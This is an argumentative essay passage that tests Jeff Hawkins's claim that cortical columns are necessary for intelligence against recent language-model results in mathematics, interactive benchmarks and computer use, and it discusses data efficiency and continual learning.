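The expectation about conversation concerns Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in writing. *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026), a post from a robotics laboratory at Brown University, accepts that language models have passed the test by many measures, though the laboratory doubts that fluency is enough for intelligence.

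Today's language models remedy some of the faults Hawkins found in the old networks. In the podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, Burger, Ahmad and Fusi compare these models with the brain. A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some of its layers relate the tokens to one another, linking "jumps" to "dog" in "the dog jumps on the table", for example. Others store much of what the model knows. The model adds each token it produces to its input, which gives it feedback and a record of what came before. Engineers achieved this without copying the neocortex. Subutai Ahmad, of Numenta, points out that such a model produces the next token from a single internal space, whereas in Numenta's theory thousands of columns each build a model and then vote.

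The way language models are trained is close to Hawkins's central idea, that intelligence comes from using memory to predict. A model predicts the next token, and the larger its error, the more its connections change. Doug Burger, of Microsoft Research, says this sounds like Ahmad's description of a cortical column. Hawkins's 2004 definition of intelligence included predicting patterns in language and mathematics. The success of language models is therefore good evidence for his broad theory, but it is also evidence against the claim that only something like a neocortex can predict well.

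### Mathematics without a neocortex

Hawkins and Blakeslee recalled an early theorem-proving program that could find only very simple theorems that mathematicians already knew. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of unpublished, research-level problems, and models are allowed to look up mathematical papers while solving them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems (13 per cent) in one run. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

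Astra also contributed to new mathematics. For more than a decade, the best result on closely spaced primes was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the limit to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. The same model also writes software and operates a computer through its screen.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

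According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because a human neocortex contributed to this proof, the FrontierMath score is better evidence of what a model can do with less guidance.

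These results are awkward for Hawkins, who wrote with Blakeslee that a machine for discovering proofs would have to learn from experience, apply old insights to new problems, and be flexible and open-ended. Either Claude and Astra acquired these abilities without cortical columns, or they lack them and discovering proofs requires less than he thought.

### Knowledge that came from people

A defender of Hawkins can reply that language models depend on text produced by human neocortices. Nicolò Fusi, also of Microsoft Research, explains that a model can predict that a cup will fall off a table because its training text describes many falling cups. The people who wrote those descriptions had seen or felt cups fall.

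Hawkins develops this reply in *For truly intelligent AI, we need to mimic the brain's sensorimotor principles*, an essay in Fast Company Middle East. He grants that ChatGPT may answer questions about cats, but says it cannot imagine how a cat feels to the touch. Here he retreats from his 2021 complaint that a network doesn't know what a cat is. He also argues that a language model cannot check whether its training text is true, whereas a person who reads that all dogs have purple fur can look at a dog.

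The essay goes further and says that deep learning "can't discover new knowledge". A model that had read every scientific paper could not determine whether there is life on Mars, because someone or something has to go there and look. Hawkins discusses AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, and says its answers were in some sense already in the experimental data.

Mathematics is a counterexample to the general claim. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not in any text that Claude had read. If a proof is not a discovery because it was implicit in the axioms, then human mathematicians have never discovered anything either. Lean also lets a model find its errors without interacting with the physical world. The Mars example is still valid, but it applies equally to a person who never leaves the library. It shows that learning about Mars requires instruments, which a spacecraft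 can carry without having a neocortex.

These machines do get their knowledge from human writing, which matters to anyone asking whether they could have arisen without us. But someone who has only read about Antarctica also got that knowledge from other people's observations, and we don't conclude that the reader's intelligence is borrowed. To show that columns are necessary, Hawkins would need to identify something that a machine cannot do with the knowledge it has acquired.

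### The cost in data and power

Developers train large language models on far more language than a child needs to learn to talk. A child hears perhaps tens of millions of words before starting school, while the models are trained on trillions. The comparison is rough, because the child also sees and touches things and inherits a brain that evolution has shaped.

The brain also uses little power, about 12 watts according to Ahmad, who attributes this partly to how little of it is active at once. About 1% of neurons fire at any moment, and only about 1% of the possible connections exist, so roughly 0.01% of the possible network is active.

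If a network reaches an ability after reading a hundred thousand times as much as a child, it still has that ability, so cortical columns were not necessary for it. The extra reading is evidence that the network is less intelligent only if we define intelligence as efficient learning, as Chollet does.

The newest results complicate matters even on that definition. ARC-AGI-3, from a line of tests that Chollet started, measures how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar interactive environments. OpenAI reports that Astra, connected to the test through OpenAI's own software, scored 99.9 per cent and used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels. With the test's standard software, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026). With either software, a model trained on an enormous amount of data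 can afterwards learn some new tasks quickly.

### Learning on the move

Burger recalls an example from *On Intelligence* in which a person repairs an uneven step on the basement stairs and stumbles the next time down. By the fourth time, the stairs feel normal because the brain has updated its predictions without disturbing anything else it knows. Ahmad cites a study of adult mice in which about 30 per cent of the synapses in one part of the brain disappeared and were replaced every four days, while the strong synapses mostly survived. He suspects that the brain constantly forms trial connections and keeps the ones that prove useful.

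A language model does not learn this way while people use it. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* explains that engineers freeze a network's connections after training, and gives this as a reason why networks struggle with novelty. OpenAI has found a partial substitute in its programming tool Codex, where the model Astra can keep notes on a long task and search its earlier work. Astra can record why a repair failed, but the note doesn't change the model's connections, so using it is more like consulting a diary than becoming used to something through experience.

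The lack of lasting learning seriously limits a system, but it doesn't stop the system from reasoning. After surgeons removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus in 1953, he could form almost no new lasting memories of events, yet he could still hold a conversation and solve problems.

Hawkins allows that movement need not be physical, and that a system can learn by moving through mathematics or the internet. By that standard, Astra moves when it clicks on a screen and sees what changes. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Its training also included reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and the successful ones become more likely. Astra therefore meets Hawkins's requirement of learning through movement to some degree during training, but not afterwards.

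If bodies matter to intelligence, these models should be worst at things that people learn by looking and handling. Large models tend to be weaker at simple visual tasks than at tasks set in text. This fits Hawkins's view that knowing an object requires a model of its shape, and that a system cannot get such a model from words. The weakness could also come from too few pictures in training or too little detail in the images that reach the model.

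Even if movement and continual learning turn out to be essential to intelligence, that would not make cortical columns essential, because bees and octopuses have none and still learn continually by moving about. Monty does the same in software. The reply is a good argument against frozen networks, but not for cortical columns, since crows, bees and Monty are all alternatives to such networks.

### Necessary, or just a good design?

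Hawkins can reject any test score as evidence of machine intelligence, because he maintains that nobody can tell from outside whether a machine is intelligent, just as nobody can tell from outside whether a toaster contains a general-purpose computer. In his view, a machine is intelligent only if it works on the right principles. He is free to define the word that way, but he also predicted that machines built on other principles would get stuck, and what those machines achieve can prove that prediction wrong. If intelligence is defined only by what a system can do, cortical columns are not necessary for at least some kinds of advanced reasoning.

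A machine can have a reference frame without a cortical column. Hawkins accepts that a chess program has one, the board. A large network might have learned something similar without anyone designing it. Researchers could test this by searching a network for activity that tracks locations on a cup while it answers questions about the cup. If they found it, Hawkins would be right about the algorithm but wrong about how engineers would arrive at it. If a network reasoned well about many shapes and had no such activity, that would be strong evidence against his claim that nothing can be generally intelligent without reference frames.

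The theory may still be valuable as a design. Hawkins expects brain-based machines to learn quickly, remember what they learned and use little power, which would help a robot that has to handle unfamiliar tools far from a data centre. But Monty, which is built on his principles, recognises household objects, and nobody has yet built a machine on those principles that can hold a conversation or prove a theorem. In 2021 he described a machine that could learn to do many things, and large networks have come much closer to that than anything modelled on columns.

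He also expects his approach to have an economic advantage. He argues that general-purpose computers beat specialised ones because they were cheaper overall and engineers put most of their effort into improving the most popular designs. In 2021 he thought of neural networks as the specialised machines. One network can now write software, operate a computer and do research mathematics, so by the same argument neural networks have the advantage. A machine based on columns would have to be much better at something before engineers had a reason to switch.
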